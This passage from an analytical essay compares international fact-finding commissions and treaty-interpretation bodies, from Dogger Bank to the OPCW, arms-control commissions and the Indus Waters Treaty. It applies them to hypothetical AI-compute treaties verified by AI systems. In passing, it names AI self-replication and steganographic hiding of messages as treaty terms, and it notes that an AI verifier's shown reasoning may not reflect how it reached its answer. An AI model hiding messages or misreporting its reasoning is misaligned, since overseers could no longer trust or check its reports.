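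All five admirals agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, but the Russian admiral believed that hostile vessels had provoked the firing. Several shells had hit the Russian cruiser *Aurora*, so the commissioners thought the flagship might have mistaken another Russian ship for the enemy. They said they lacked the information to explain why the ships had kept firing to port.

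The majority also concluded that Rojdestvensky had not been justified in opening fire, because no torpedo boats were there. According to the Press Association's *North Sea Commission*, Russia's representatives had argued that the circumstances justified a commander in firing, which would make his reasonable beliefs matter more than the ships actually present. The majority itself thought Rojdestvensky's standing orders reasonable given the warnings. This part of the disagreement was about when a commander may fire on a suspected enemy, and the admirals could not resolve it by working out which ships were where.

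Russia accepted the report and paid Britain about 300,000 dollars. But its representatives had offered to compensate the victims nearly two weeks before the report came out, so the payment is weak evidence that the findings changed any minds in Russia. The commissioners also declared that their findings did not discredit the admiral's military qualities or his humanity, which probably made the report easier to accept.

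### The *Red Crusader*

In 1961 Denmark and Britain gave a commission a narrower set of questions. On 29 May the Danish fisheries inspection ship *Niels Ebbesen* had arrested a Scottish trawler, the *Red Crusader*, on suspicion of fishing too close to the Faroe Islands. The limit was a blue line on a map that the two governments had agreed in 1959. The skipper denied fishing inside it. He followed the Danes towards port for a few hours, then locked up the two Danish sailors on board and fled, and the Danish captain fired on him.

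Edward Heath, the government's foreign affairs spokesman in the House of Commons, told the House that the commission would inquire into the facts and the government would then form its own judgment (Hansard, 1961). *Exchange of Notes* (1961), in the UK Treaty Series, appointed Professors Charles de Visscher and André Gros and Captain Moolenburgh. They were to establish the facts before, during and after the arrest, including whether the trawler had been inside the blue line while fishing or with its fishing gear unstowed. The governments promised to accept the findings as final, which the Hague rules had not required. The governments also let the commission decide by majority what its mandate covered.

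According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident*, the commission used the Danish ship's radar readings to place the trawler inside the line from 21.00 to 21.14. The commission found no proof of fishing, but found that the gear was not stowed. Asking about both was sensible, because another ship can see whether a trawler has stowed its gear but can't easily see what a net is doing under water.

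The commissioners then went further than Heath had described. They held that the trawler's escape did not justify such violent action and that the Danish captain should have tried other means. A member of parliament quoted in Hansard (1962) summarised them as finding that the Danish ship had exceeded the legitimate use of force by firing solid shot without warning and by endangering lives. The commissioners also called the conduct of the British naval officers who had intervened "impeccable". Whether a patrol ship may fire on a fleeing trawler is a question of law, and even a complete record of when each shot was fired that night and where it landed would not settle it.

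Heath confirmed that Britain accepted the findings as final (Hansard, 1962). Denmark had promised to do the same, but a Danish minister said it did not currently intend to change its rules on live fire because of the report (Hansard, *Fisheries Danish inspection vessels*). Those rules allowed live rounds as a last resort. The two governments finally settled by waiving all claims and charges against each other (Hansard, *Scottish trawler Red Crusader incident*), so neither had to act on the commission's view of the shooting.

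Germany and the Netherlands had kept closer to the Hague model in 1921. They asked a commission only what had caused the loss of a Dutch steamer in March 1916, according to the International Commission of Inquiry's *Tubantia* (1922).

### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. It is a permanent body with its own inspectors and a network of approved laboratories. For Syria, it has one team, the Fact-Finding Mission, to investigate whether someone used chemicals as a weapon, and another, the Investigation and Identification Team, to investigate who did.

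The mission had no mandate to assign blame. In March 2019, for example, it concluded that a chemical attack had taken place in the city of Douma but did not name an attacker. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* recounts that a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations had named perpetrators until Russia vetoed it. In June 2018 the conference of the Convention's member states therefore instructed the OPCW's own staff to identify those responsible, and the identification team began work a year later.

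The team's fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, concerns an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The Fact-Finding Mission had already found that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon there. The identification team considered four explanations:

1. Someone released a real chemical agent and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack to mislead investigators.
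2. Nobody released any chemical, and people faked the videos and the symptoms around an empty commercial cylinder.
3. An aircraft dropped the chemical.
4. Someone on the ground launched or spread it.

The evidence would differ under each of these explanations. The patients' symptoms would be genuine if someone had planted the cylinder after a real release, but fake if there had been no chemical at all. A cylinder that fell from a helicopter should have damage consistent with a fall. The team's experts simulated more than 40,000 trajectories, and laboratories examined the cylinder's corrosion, paint and brass valve for signs of chlorine. The team also assessed 53 witness statements and consulted nine outside specialists who had not previously worked on the incident.

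The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, which burst and injured 35 people the team could name. This is the usual standard for international fact-finding and is lower than a criminal court's.

The team makes only factual findings. It has no authority to decide whether Syria broke the Convention, and leaves that decision to the OPCW's political bodies. Its report defines a factual finding as one that links an act to a person or an organisation, and a legal finding as one that determines whether the act was wrongful and what follows from that. The admirals of 1905 and the *Red Crusader* commissioners did not distinguish the two as clearly.

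Russia, which had backed the Syrian government in the war, rejects the team altogether despite its narrow mandate. In TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025), the Russian representative Vladimir Tarabrin argues that the Convention does not allow the organisation to identify violators. This objection is about how to interpret the Convention, so chemical evidence can't settle it. The conference relied on its responsibility under Article VIII to oversee the Convention and review compliance with it. That is a reasonable basis for gathering facts, especially since the team can't issue verdicts.

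Russia also disputes the evidence. In *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*, Nebenzia argues that armed groups and air strikes have disturbed so many Syrian sites that nobody can trust new samples from them. He also alleges that OPCW officials falsified the report on Douma by rewriting the inspectors' draft. The point about disturbed sites is fair in general, but it is weaker for the Kafr Zeita cylinder, which has been in OPCW storage since April 2017. Investigators still have to account for the six months before that.

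Independent experts could examine complaints of this sort one by one, but even if they resolved every one, a government that denies the team's right to exist would have no reason to accept its findings. Arab News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Daesh for 2015 Syria attack* reports that the team has also blamed Daesh, the Islamic State group, for a mustard gas attack in 2015, so its record does not suggest that it favours one side.

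### Fact-finding in proposals for AI agreements

An agreement to limit AI would raise factual questions about what large groups of AI chips had been doing. Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. Investigators would check that the work a state declares is the work its chips really did, and that the state has no undeclared work or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six sources of evidence:

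| Source | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Traces of what each chip ran | The chips' suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems |
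| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Other states can't easily check it |

Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon, because they need little new technology. Determined states could probably get round the chip features and attached devices until researchers have done much more work on them.

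Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two methods each miss 30 per cent of violations, and their failures are unrelated, together they will miss only 9 per cent. But a government that controlled both the staff and the building might defeat both methods, and the second would then add little.

These proposals also offer another way to make fact-finding independent. The Hague rules relied on commissioners from other countries, whereas Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that both sides have inspected and small "trusted clusters" of chips that both sides can physically guard. Belmark's software could run on such a cluster without Arland getting a copy. A device that neither side can secretly alter could make the measurements more trustworthy, but people would still have to decide what to measure and what the results mean.

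### What an inquiry could do with two AI verifiers

Suppose Arland and Belmark have a treaty that sets a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and they ask a commission to investigate the disputed training run at Belmark's laboratory. Both countries' verifiers agree that adjusting the parameters took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, but Arland's verifier attributes another 4 × 10²⁴ to the synthetic practice problems, while Belmark's attributes only 1 × 10²⁴.

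The commission could begin by giving both verifiers the same chip records and power readings. If their figures then matched, their earlier difference would have come from the data. The commission would then need to find out whether the extra records were genuine and why one government had lacked them.

If the figures still differed, each verifier would have to show its calculation, and the commission would look for the step where the two diverge. Both calculations might use the same number of chips, running time and peak speed, but Arland's might assume that the chips reached 40 per cent of that speed and Belmark's 10 per cent, which would explain the fourfold gap. Since the calculation a model shows is not always how it produced its answer, the commission should then rerun Belmark's verifier with the 40 per cent figure. If it did not return 4 × 10²⁴, something else was affecting its answer.

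The commission could then order a new measurement. It might re-run a random sample of the laboratory's declared work on a trusted cluster with the same kind of chip and measure the speed. Each verifier would record its prediction beforehand, so that neither government could explain away the result. Representatives of both governments could watch, as the 1907 rules require when a commission examines a site. American and Soviet scientists used the same basic approach in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests.

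The measurement would not need to be very precise. The parameters took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 2 × 10²⁴ below the limit, and the synthetic data would use up that margin if the chips ran at 20 per cent of their peak speed. If the sample ran at 35 per cent and was typical, the synthetic data took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which brings the total to 1.15 × 10²⁵, above the limit of 10²⁵. The commission would then have shown that Belmark's figure was too low. It would not have shown whether Belmark had done other work that it never declared, because the sample came only from declared work.

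### Where fact-finding fails

A commission can do little of this if the accused state refuses access. The Syrian government kept the identification team out of the country until President Assad fled in December 2024. The new authorities let the team in and gave it documents the following September, but security and practical problems kept it from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished its report. By then its experts thought a visit would add little, because so much time had passed and the site was damaged.

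Elsewhere in Syria, OPCW inspectors had better access and the new authorities' support, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other chemical munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack. The discovery weakens Nebenzia's earlier claim that attempts to start new inspections were unjustified, though investigators still have to establish who controlled each site and when.

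A treaty can penalize states that refuse inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest making a failure to cooperate a violation in itself, and note that other states could also presume that the uncooperative state was hiding a more serious breach. The first rule is easy to apply because everyone can see when inspectors have been kept out. The presumption is riskier because a state may keep inspectors out to protect a legitimate secret, such as the design of a model that the treaty allows.

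The accuser can also block an inquiry by keeping its evidence secret, as the United States did with its evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile. Ifft proposes that governments use their intelligence to direct inspectors to a suspicious site without revealing how they learned of it. The inspectors could then collect evidence that everyone can examine. He admits that an unexplained tip is less credible. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised UN inspectors information that would incriminate the Iraqi government but did not deliver it, either because it withheld some of what it had or because the information did not exist. A tip also helps less when the main evidence is a recording of a past missile flight, because there may be nothing left at the site.

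An inquiry with full access and all the evidence can still fail if its findings assume a disputed reading of the treaty. Some assumptions about what the treaty means are harmless because the parties don't dispute them. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so the finding that someone used a cylinder "as a weapon" at Kafr Zeita applies part of the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon. But Syria denied using chemical weapons at all and did not argue that dropping chlorine on people was legal.

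Similar wording would decide the case in the AI example. If the commission reported that Belmark had used 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations "to train" its model, it would be ruling that synthetic data counts towards the limit, which the two governments might dispute. It should instead report 8 × 10²⁴ operations for adjusting parameters and 3.5 × 10²⁴ for generating practice problems, and state whether the problems were public, in case that matters under some reading. Both governments could accept those figures, but they would still need someone to decide which operations count.

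## Bodies that can settle what a treaty means

Suppose both governments accept the commission's figures for Belmark's laboratory. Arland still reports a breach and Belmark still denies one, because they disagree about whether generating synthetic data counts as training. Measuring the chips again won't settle that. The governments need a decision from someone whose authority both accept, even when the decision goes against them. A professor of treaty law might give a better answer than either government, but Belmark has no duty to follow it.

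The two governments in a bilateral treaty can settle its meaning by agreeing on it. In a treaty with many members, a conference of the parties may have some authority to do this. States can also give that authority to a court or an arbitrator.

### Agreement between the parties

An authentic interpretation is one that the parties to a treaty agree on. Gardiner (2015) writes in *Treaty Interpretation* that a clear agreement of this kind will usually outweigh everything else an interpreter considers. He quotes the international lawyer James Crawford, who said that the parties "own the treaty". For a treaty between two states, the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention, holds that an agreed interpretation prevails and takes on the nature of a treaty, whatever its form. The two states could have changed the text, so they can also agree on what it means. Arland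 and Belmark could therefore end their dispute by signing a one-sentence agreement about synthetic data.

A shared interpretation can take a simple form. Gardiner describes a Canadian case from the 1990s about whether a tax treaty with the United States exempted a lump-sum pension payment from Canadian tax. The US Treasury had published a technical explanation of the treaty, and Canada's finance department had confirmed that it reflected what the negotiators understood. The court relied on the explanation, which included an example that effectively settled the question.

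Some agreements are too loose to settle what a treaty means. Crawford warned that "not every press release is equal to every other press release", and a vague joint statement may itself need interpreting. Gardiner also urges caution when an agreed "interpretation" seems to change the treaty without following its amendment procedure.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow each set up a consultative commission where the parties could reach such agreements. Podvig and Woolf report that most of the questions raised there were technical, and that the two sides could resolve them with an explanation or a change of procedure. Some were about the meaning of a treaty's terms. The ABM Treaty, for example, forbade testing air defences "in an ABM mode" without defining the phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*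 (2000), the United States issued its own definition in 1972, and the two governments agreed on a common one in 1978. The details of the common definition were still classified in 2000.

A commission has no outside member to break a tie, so either government can block a decision or stay away from meetings. The United States first raised its concerns about Russia's 9M729 missile in 2013, but the INF Treaty's commission did not formally meet to discuss them until late 2016.

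### Numbers in place of words

In early 1987, during the dispute over the broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty, Nitze explored a way round the dispute with Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev. Nitze then described the idea to John Rhinelander, the former legal adviser to the ABM delegation, in a meeting recorded in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Nitze said the choice between the broad and narrow interpretations was not the central issue. Rhinelander agreed and said the real issue was what counted as a "component".

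For large phased-array radars, the treaty already had a numerical test for that question. It restricted any whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. A 100,000-watt radar with a 40-square-metre antenna, for example, came to four million and was restricted.

Nitze and Velikhov wanted similar thresholds for lasers, particle beams and weapons that destroy a target by collision, with continuous and pulsed lasers treated separately. Each side could freely test devices below the thresholds. For devices above them, the two sides would agree on what counted as testing in an ABM mode. Limits would apply to sensors only if a party tested them together with a weapon.

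Thresholds would have let the parties avoid arguing about what they had agreed in 1972. Nitze and Rhinelander both supported the plan, even though they disagreed in the same conversation about whether Karpov had accepted limits on new technologies. The plan would also have raised new factual questions, since each side would have had to estimate the power of the other's lasers, much as seismologists had to estimate the yield of Soviet bombs.

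Nitze and Rhinelander disagreed about what would apply if the plan failed. Nitze thought that without an agreement, the treaty did not limit tests of devices that the parties had not yet accepted as components. Rhinelander wanted a "rule of reason", under which a device close to replacing a radar would already raise a problem. The default matters because a government has little reason to reach an agreement if it may do as it likes until then. Washington and Moscow never adopted thresholds for lasers.

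They did agree on numbers for a different gap in the treaty. It limited defences against "strategic" missiles but not against shorter-range "theatre" missiles, and it did not say where one category ended and the other began. In 1972 the parties had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres, and the United States wanted to build defences against missiles like it. Talks began in late 1993. The Congressional Research Service describes positions that were far apart:

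| Question | First American position | First Russian position | Agreement of September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast a target may a theatre defence face? | Up to 5 km/s | Below 3 km/s | Up to 5 km/s in tests |
| How long a range may the target have? | No limit | 3,500 km | 3,500 km in tests |
| How fast may the interceptor fly? | No limit | 3 km/s | No limit, but different rules above 3 km/s |
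| What counts as an ability to stop strategic missiles? | Only what tests have demonstrated | Any such ability, tested or not | Tests decide for slower interceptors; each side judges its own faster ones |

Modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second, so a defence tested only against targets slower than 5 kilometres per second would have shown little ability to stop them. The American THAAD interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second and complied automatically if its targets stayed within the limits. A planned naval interceptor with a speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second had to respect the same target limits, but the United States would still have to decide for itself whether the system complied with the ABM Treaty. The parties also banned space-based theatre interceptors because these were hard to distinguish from strategic ones.

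The agreement therefore settled the meaning for slower interceptors and left much of it open for faster ones. It also produced a new interpretive disagreement over the parties' promise to consult about faster systems. Some Russian observers took this to mean that both sides had to approve a system before the United States could deploy it, but the Clinton administration said Russia had no veto.

Even when two governments agree on what a treaty means, they may lack the domestic authority to put their agreement into effect. The administration had called the talks an effort to "clarify" the treaty, which would not need the Senate's consent, but in 1996 it conceded that the rule for slower interceptors would be a substantive change. President Clinton promised to submit the agreements to the Senate but had not done so by April 2000, and they never entered into force.

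### The red box

Russia and the United States had less difficulty under START over the RS-24, the Topol-M missile with extra warheads, because neither government wanted a dispute. In the early 2000s Russia was retiring old missiles that carried several warheads each, and the only missile it was producing carried one. START required any new type of missile to differ substantially from existing types, so that a state could not evade the ban on adding warheads by renaming a missile.

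Podvig and Woolf think that Russia did more or less that. Inspectors would normally have told a new type from an old one by differences related to function, but these two missiles had none. START's consultative commission therefore agreed on the red-painted box and on marking the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar. The United States never raised the missile as a compliance concern.

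The box's only function was to give inspectors something to look for. The agreement let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed, though START's overall ceilings still applied. The agreement was a very weak interpretation of the original text, but it worked because the treaty's parties accepted it.

An AI verifier that had only START's original text and accurate drawings of both missiles would probably have reported a violation. It would also have needed the commission's decision to reach the verdict the parties wanted. *Treaty-Following AI* says more generally that AI agents would need frequent retraining, or access to a database of later agreements, to keep up with the parties' decisions.

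### Conferences of the parties

When a treaty has nearly 200 members, it is hard to get all of them to sign an interpretation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a conference of member states, which tries to decide by consensus and, if that fails, can adopt a decision by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

In December 2021 the conference decided that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose under the Convention. The decision interpreted the Convention without changing its text, which allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". This exception lets police use tear gas. In 2002 Russian forces had pumped an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, which act on the central nervous system, into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages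 died, most of them from the drugs. Russia acknowledged using such a drug, so the issue was whether the exception covered it.

Russia voted against the 2021 decision, which limits its authority. In 2014 the International Court of Justice held that resolutions the International Whaling Commission had passed without Japan's support were not an agreement between the parties about what the whaling convention meant. By the same reasoning, the 2021 decision is good evidence of how most members read the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it is not an authentic interpretation by all of them. A Russian verifier could apply the older, looser reading and still have a legal argument for it.

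The conference handled the novichok nerve agents differently, by changing the Convention's schedules, which are its lists of chemicals. In March 2018 someone used one of these agents to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. They disagreed about the facts, since neither government claimed that the Convention permitted such a poisoning.

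Novichok agents were nevertheless missing from the schedules, which determine what states must declare and open to inspection. The schedules identify chemicals by their structure, so interpretation could not add the missing agents. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026) describes the bargaining over new entries. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals that included at least 300 billion theoretically possible structures. Russia wanted to limit those families to seven structures and to add some chemicals of a kind the US Army had explored. A compromise took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the schedules.

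The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. Canfil overlooks this definition in concluding that the other members could not find Russia in breach over the Salisbury poisoning because the agent was unlisted. That agent was illegal even before the schedules were expanded in 2020, and the unlisted agent used on Navalny was illegal afterwards. A list is easy for a verifier to apply, but a verifier that checked only the schedules would have cleared both poisonings.

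### Courts and arbitrators

A court can rule against a state that disagrees with it, but only if the state has accepted its jurisdiction. The treaties between Washington and Moscow named no adjudicator. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only by mutual agreement. The Court's general jurisdiction would not have helped with the ABM Treaty either, because the Soviet Union had never accepted it. The United States ended its own acceptance in October 1985, the month of McFarlane's broadcast, after the Court agreed to hear a complaint from Nicaragua.

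Governments have reasons to keep disputes about their weapons out of court. The evidence is often secret, and a judgment could forbid a weapon that a government considers essential. Negotiators can also offer incentives that courts cannot. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar partly because it wanted START. A court that applied START's text to the RS-24 would probably have ruled against Russia, which neither Moscow nor Washington wanted.

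States have sometimes regretted giving a tribunal this power. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization reserved formal interpretation to a body of state representatives, but *Treaty-Following AI* notes that the organization's panels and Appellate Body came to do much of the interpreting. The United States, objecting that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers, blocked the appointment of new members. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals.

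### The sanctions on Iran

The dispute over UN Security Council Resolution 2231 shows what can happen when no body can settle what a text means. The resolution is not a treaty, but governments argue about its words in much the same way. It endorsed the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme and lifted earlier UN sanctions. Under its "snapback" provision, a participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

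France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave that notice in August 2025. UN News' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025) reports that the Council then voted down a proposal to continue the relief. The disagreement is about the legal effect of these steps, not whether they took place.

Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, describes the two readings in its *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The three European governments and their supporters hold that the notice was valid, that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed, and that the old sanctions are back in force, along with the committee and expert panel that oversaw them. China, Russia and Iran hold that the snapback never took effect, so the whole resolution expired on schedule on 18 October 2025. Iran's ambassador said the resolution had "ceased to have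 any legal effect", according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

The text favors the Europeans on who may complain, since it refers to what the notifying state "believes" to be significant non-performance. It is less clear on the objection that they first had to complete the deal's own dispute procedure.

The Council wrote the resolution, so it has the best claim to interpret it. Gardiner cites a principle of the Permanent Court of International Justice that authoritative interpretation belongs to whoever has the power to change the rule. But any of the five permanent members can veto a substantive decision, and they are on opposite sides of this dispute. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so in June 2026 eleven members were able to outvote Russia and China to hold a meeting on the sanctions committee,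 according to a United Nations meeting record. The majority could discuss the sanctions under its own reading, but it could not make the sanctions system operate. Liberia's representative complained that the Council had let "competing legal interpretations" displace its collective responsibility.

The deadlock spread to other business. Russia told the Council that it and China had blocked the March 2026 programme of work because of the dispute, according to a United Nations transcript. By August the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that in September the UN's nuclear inspectorate referred Iran to the Council for the first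 time in 20 years, while the sanctions committee was paralysed.

On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel for a year. The panel had no members because the Council had never approved those the Secretary-General proposed, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The United States said it would turn to appointing a committee chair and updating the list of sanctions targets, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports. By 1 October the United States was also seeking a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

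A new monitoring body could find out who is selling weapons to Iran, but it could not decide whether the sale is illegal. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without facing a veto, though the opinion would not be binding. For now, each government acts on its own interpretation.

### Adjudicators for treaty-following AI

States could avoid such a deadlock by choosing in advance who will interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses ways to do this for AI agents that have to obey a treaty, and most of its suggestions would also suit AI verifiers.

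The parties could start by writing their own interpretive rules, since the Vienna Convention's rules are defaults that states may depart from. They could give a special meaning to terms that have no settled one, such as "self-replication" or "steganographic communication" (AI systems hiding messages inside ordinary text). They could also rank the treaty's obligations in case they conflict, and add further rules by later agreement.

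Under one proposed rule, agents would look mainly at how other treaty-following agents had applied the treaty, so that their interpretations converge. This would protect them from false records planted online, but if most agents made the same mistake early on, later agents would treat it as established practice. The rule would be worse for verifiers, because a state could run its own verifier on thousands of invented cases and present the verdicts as precedent.

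No set of rules can cover every case, so the paper also suggests a special tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. It could rule on both real incidents and hypothetical ones. Agents might eventually extrapolate from its case law to new situations. The paper's main reason for using a human tribunal is to stop an AI from reaching a strange legal conclusion by itself and acting on it.

Rulings on hypothetical cases would have helped Arland and Belmark. Before either country had trained a large model, a tribunal could have ruled on an invented laboratory that generated private practice problems. Neither government would have known which of them the ruling would hurt, so both might have accepted it more readily than a ruling on Belmark's actual laboratory.

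The paper recognises that such a tribunal could drift away from what the parties wanted until one of them left the treaty. But a tribunal that can revise its interpretations also avoids binding the agents permanently to a text written at one moment. The parties would still have to decide whether the tribunal should apply international law or other principles they had agreed on. Existing treaties would be harder to adapt, since any interpreters they already have may resist a rival.

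### After the ruling

A ruling ends the disagreement between the governments, but their verifiers may still reach different verdicts. Belmark's verifier, for example, may have learned from hundreds of old verdicts that left out synthetic data. The governments should give both verifiers the settled reading in the same words, and remove or correct old verdicts that relied on the rejected reading.

They then need to test whether the verifiers apply it. Suppose the tribunal rules that generating synthetic data counts as training, even if the laboratory later discards the data, unless it publishes them. The governments could agree on the right verdicts for a set of invented cases, each with 8 × 10²⁴ operations for adjusting parameters:

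| Synthetic data | Operations that count | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, all private | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | Breach |
| 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, all published | 8 × 10²⁴ | No breach |
| 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, half for published data | 9.75 × 10²⁴ | No breach |
| 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, all private, most data discarded | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | Breach |

Both verifiers should give the agreed verdict in every case, both before and after Arland and Belmark swap places in the file. A verifier that gets only the last case wrong has probably missed the rule about discarded data. If a verifier's errors follow no pattern, rewording the reading is less likely to help.

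A perfect score is stronger evidence of accuracy when the test has more cases. A verifier that is wrong with probability *p* on each case will pass *n* independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a perfect score on 300 cases suggests an error rate below about 1 per cent. That could still mean ten wrong verdicts in 1,000 launcher movements. The estimate also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and that the verifier has not seen them before, so a third party should write some of them and keep them secret. If the verifiers pass and then disagree about a real laboratory, the governments should look first for a difference in the facts.

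### Whether to settle everything

Diplomats might object that many treaties would not exist if their meaning had to be settled in advance. The negotiators of 1972 left "strategic" undefined, and the test ban does not define an explosion. Governments that can't agree on a hard case can often sign a text that postpones it, and a treaty that is clear about most cases may be much better than none. *Treaty-Following AI* partly accepts this. It suggests that AI agents could handle far longer and more detailed treaties than people can, but concedes that states may lack the time, staff or agreement to write them, and that a longer text can contain more ambiguities.

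The objection is strongest before a treaty is signed. Afterwards, the postponed question may cause trouble for the parties, as it did for years over lasers in orbit. How much trouble it causes may depend on the kind of imprecision they chose. Canfil distinguishes vague words such as "ready", whose boundaries are unclear, from general words such as "vehicle", which cover a wide class. "Vehicle" plainly covers kinds of vehicle that nobody had invented when the rule was written.

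To test the effect of wording, Canfil asked 450 people with legal training to advise whether a new satellite counted towards a limit in an invented treaty. When the treaty defined satellites in specific technical terms, they applied the limit to an ordinary satellite but not to one with an unfamiliar kind of orbit. When the terms were looser, they tended to apply it to both. Telling some of them that their client was the government that had built the satellite made no significant difference to their conclusions.

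The looser version mixed general provisions with vague ones, so the experiment does not measure the effect of vagueness alone. The participants also competed for prizes with a single piece of advice, whereas a government can keep looking until it finds a lawyer who agrees with it. Still, the results suggest that negotiators who can't foresee a technology should prefer a broad category to a vague one.

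AI verifiers would make deliberate ambiguity harder to maintain. A government can choose to overlook an awkward case, as the United States did with the RS-24, but a verifier that must answer "breach" or "no breach" will force the parties to confront the question their negotiators avoided. The parties could instead mark the provisions they have left open and have their verifiers return "unsettled" for cases that depend on them. Those cases would then go to the consultative commission, which could agree on an answer or leave the question open for longer.

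## Who decides which kind of dispute it is

If one body establishes facts and another settles meaning, someone has to decide which one hears a given dispute, and that choice can affect who wins. Belmark would prefer that engineers hear the dispute about its laboratory if it expects them to count operations the way it does. Arland would prefer a tribunal, whose ruling could also apply to Belmark's future laboratories. India and Pakistan have disagreed over a choice like this since 2016, although the drafters of their 1960 Indus Waters Treaty tried to settle the question.

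### Three routes for one question

The Indus Waters Treaty divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. India has the three eastern rivers. It must let the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, flow on to Pakistan, but it may build hydroelectric plants on them upstream. These must be "run-of-river" plants, which can hold back only a little water. An annex limits their design in detail, because a country that can store or release a river's water at will has power over the farms downstream.

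Article IX says how to resolve disagreements. The Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023) quotes it in full, and it works like this:

1. A commission with one member from each country examines any "question" about the treaty's interpretation or application, or about a fact that might amount to a breach. It tries to settle the question by agreement.
2. If it fails, the question becomes a "difference". A neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer, decides the difference if either commissioner thinks it falls within a list of technical subjects and either one requests an expert.
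3. Any other difference becomes a "dispute". The governments negotiate, and if that fails, either of them can take it to a court of arbitration, which normally has seven members and includes both lawyers and engineers.
4. Nobody can start a court case over a difference while an expert is dealing with it.

The commission works much like the consultative commissions used in arms control and had met 118 times by May 2022. If its members can't agree on whether a difference is on the technical list, the expert decides, and may have to hand over all or part of the difference. The court can decide any question about the treaty, including every technical question the expert can hear.

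The drafters sorted the questions on the list by subject and did not separate facts from meaning, so an engineering question can still depend on what a word means. For example, the list includes whether a plant's design conforms to the treaty's criteria. This is a question of application, and an engineer needs both the dam's dimensions and a reading of the criteria to answer it.

### The first two cases

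Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in January 2005 over India's Baglihar plant on the Chenab, and the expert ruled in February 2007. Sanan (2025), in *The Indus Waters Treaty*, calls this the first concrete use of the procedure outside the commission and says it determined the permissible freeboard, the height of the dam above the water. The expert also had to work out the plant's pondage, the water it may store to generate more electricity when demand is high.

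Pakistan later complained that the expert had taken a definition of "firm power" from the American Society of Civil Engineers instead of the treaty, and had confused the purpose of pondage with the method of calculating it. Both complaints are about what the treaty means. India, however, cited the expert's method to support its own calculations for later plants, using an engineer's answer about one dam as an argument about how to read the treaty.

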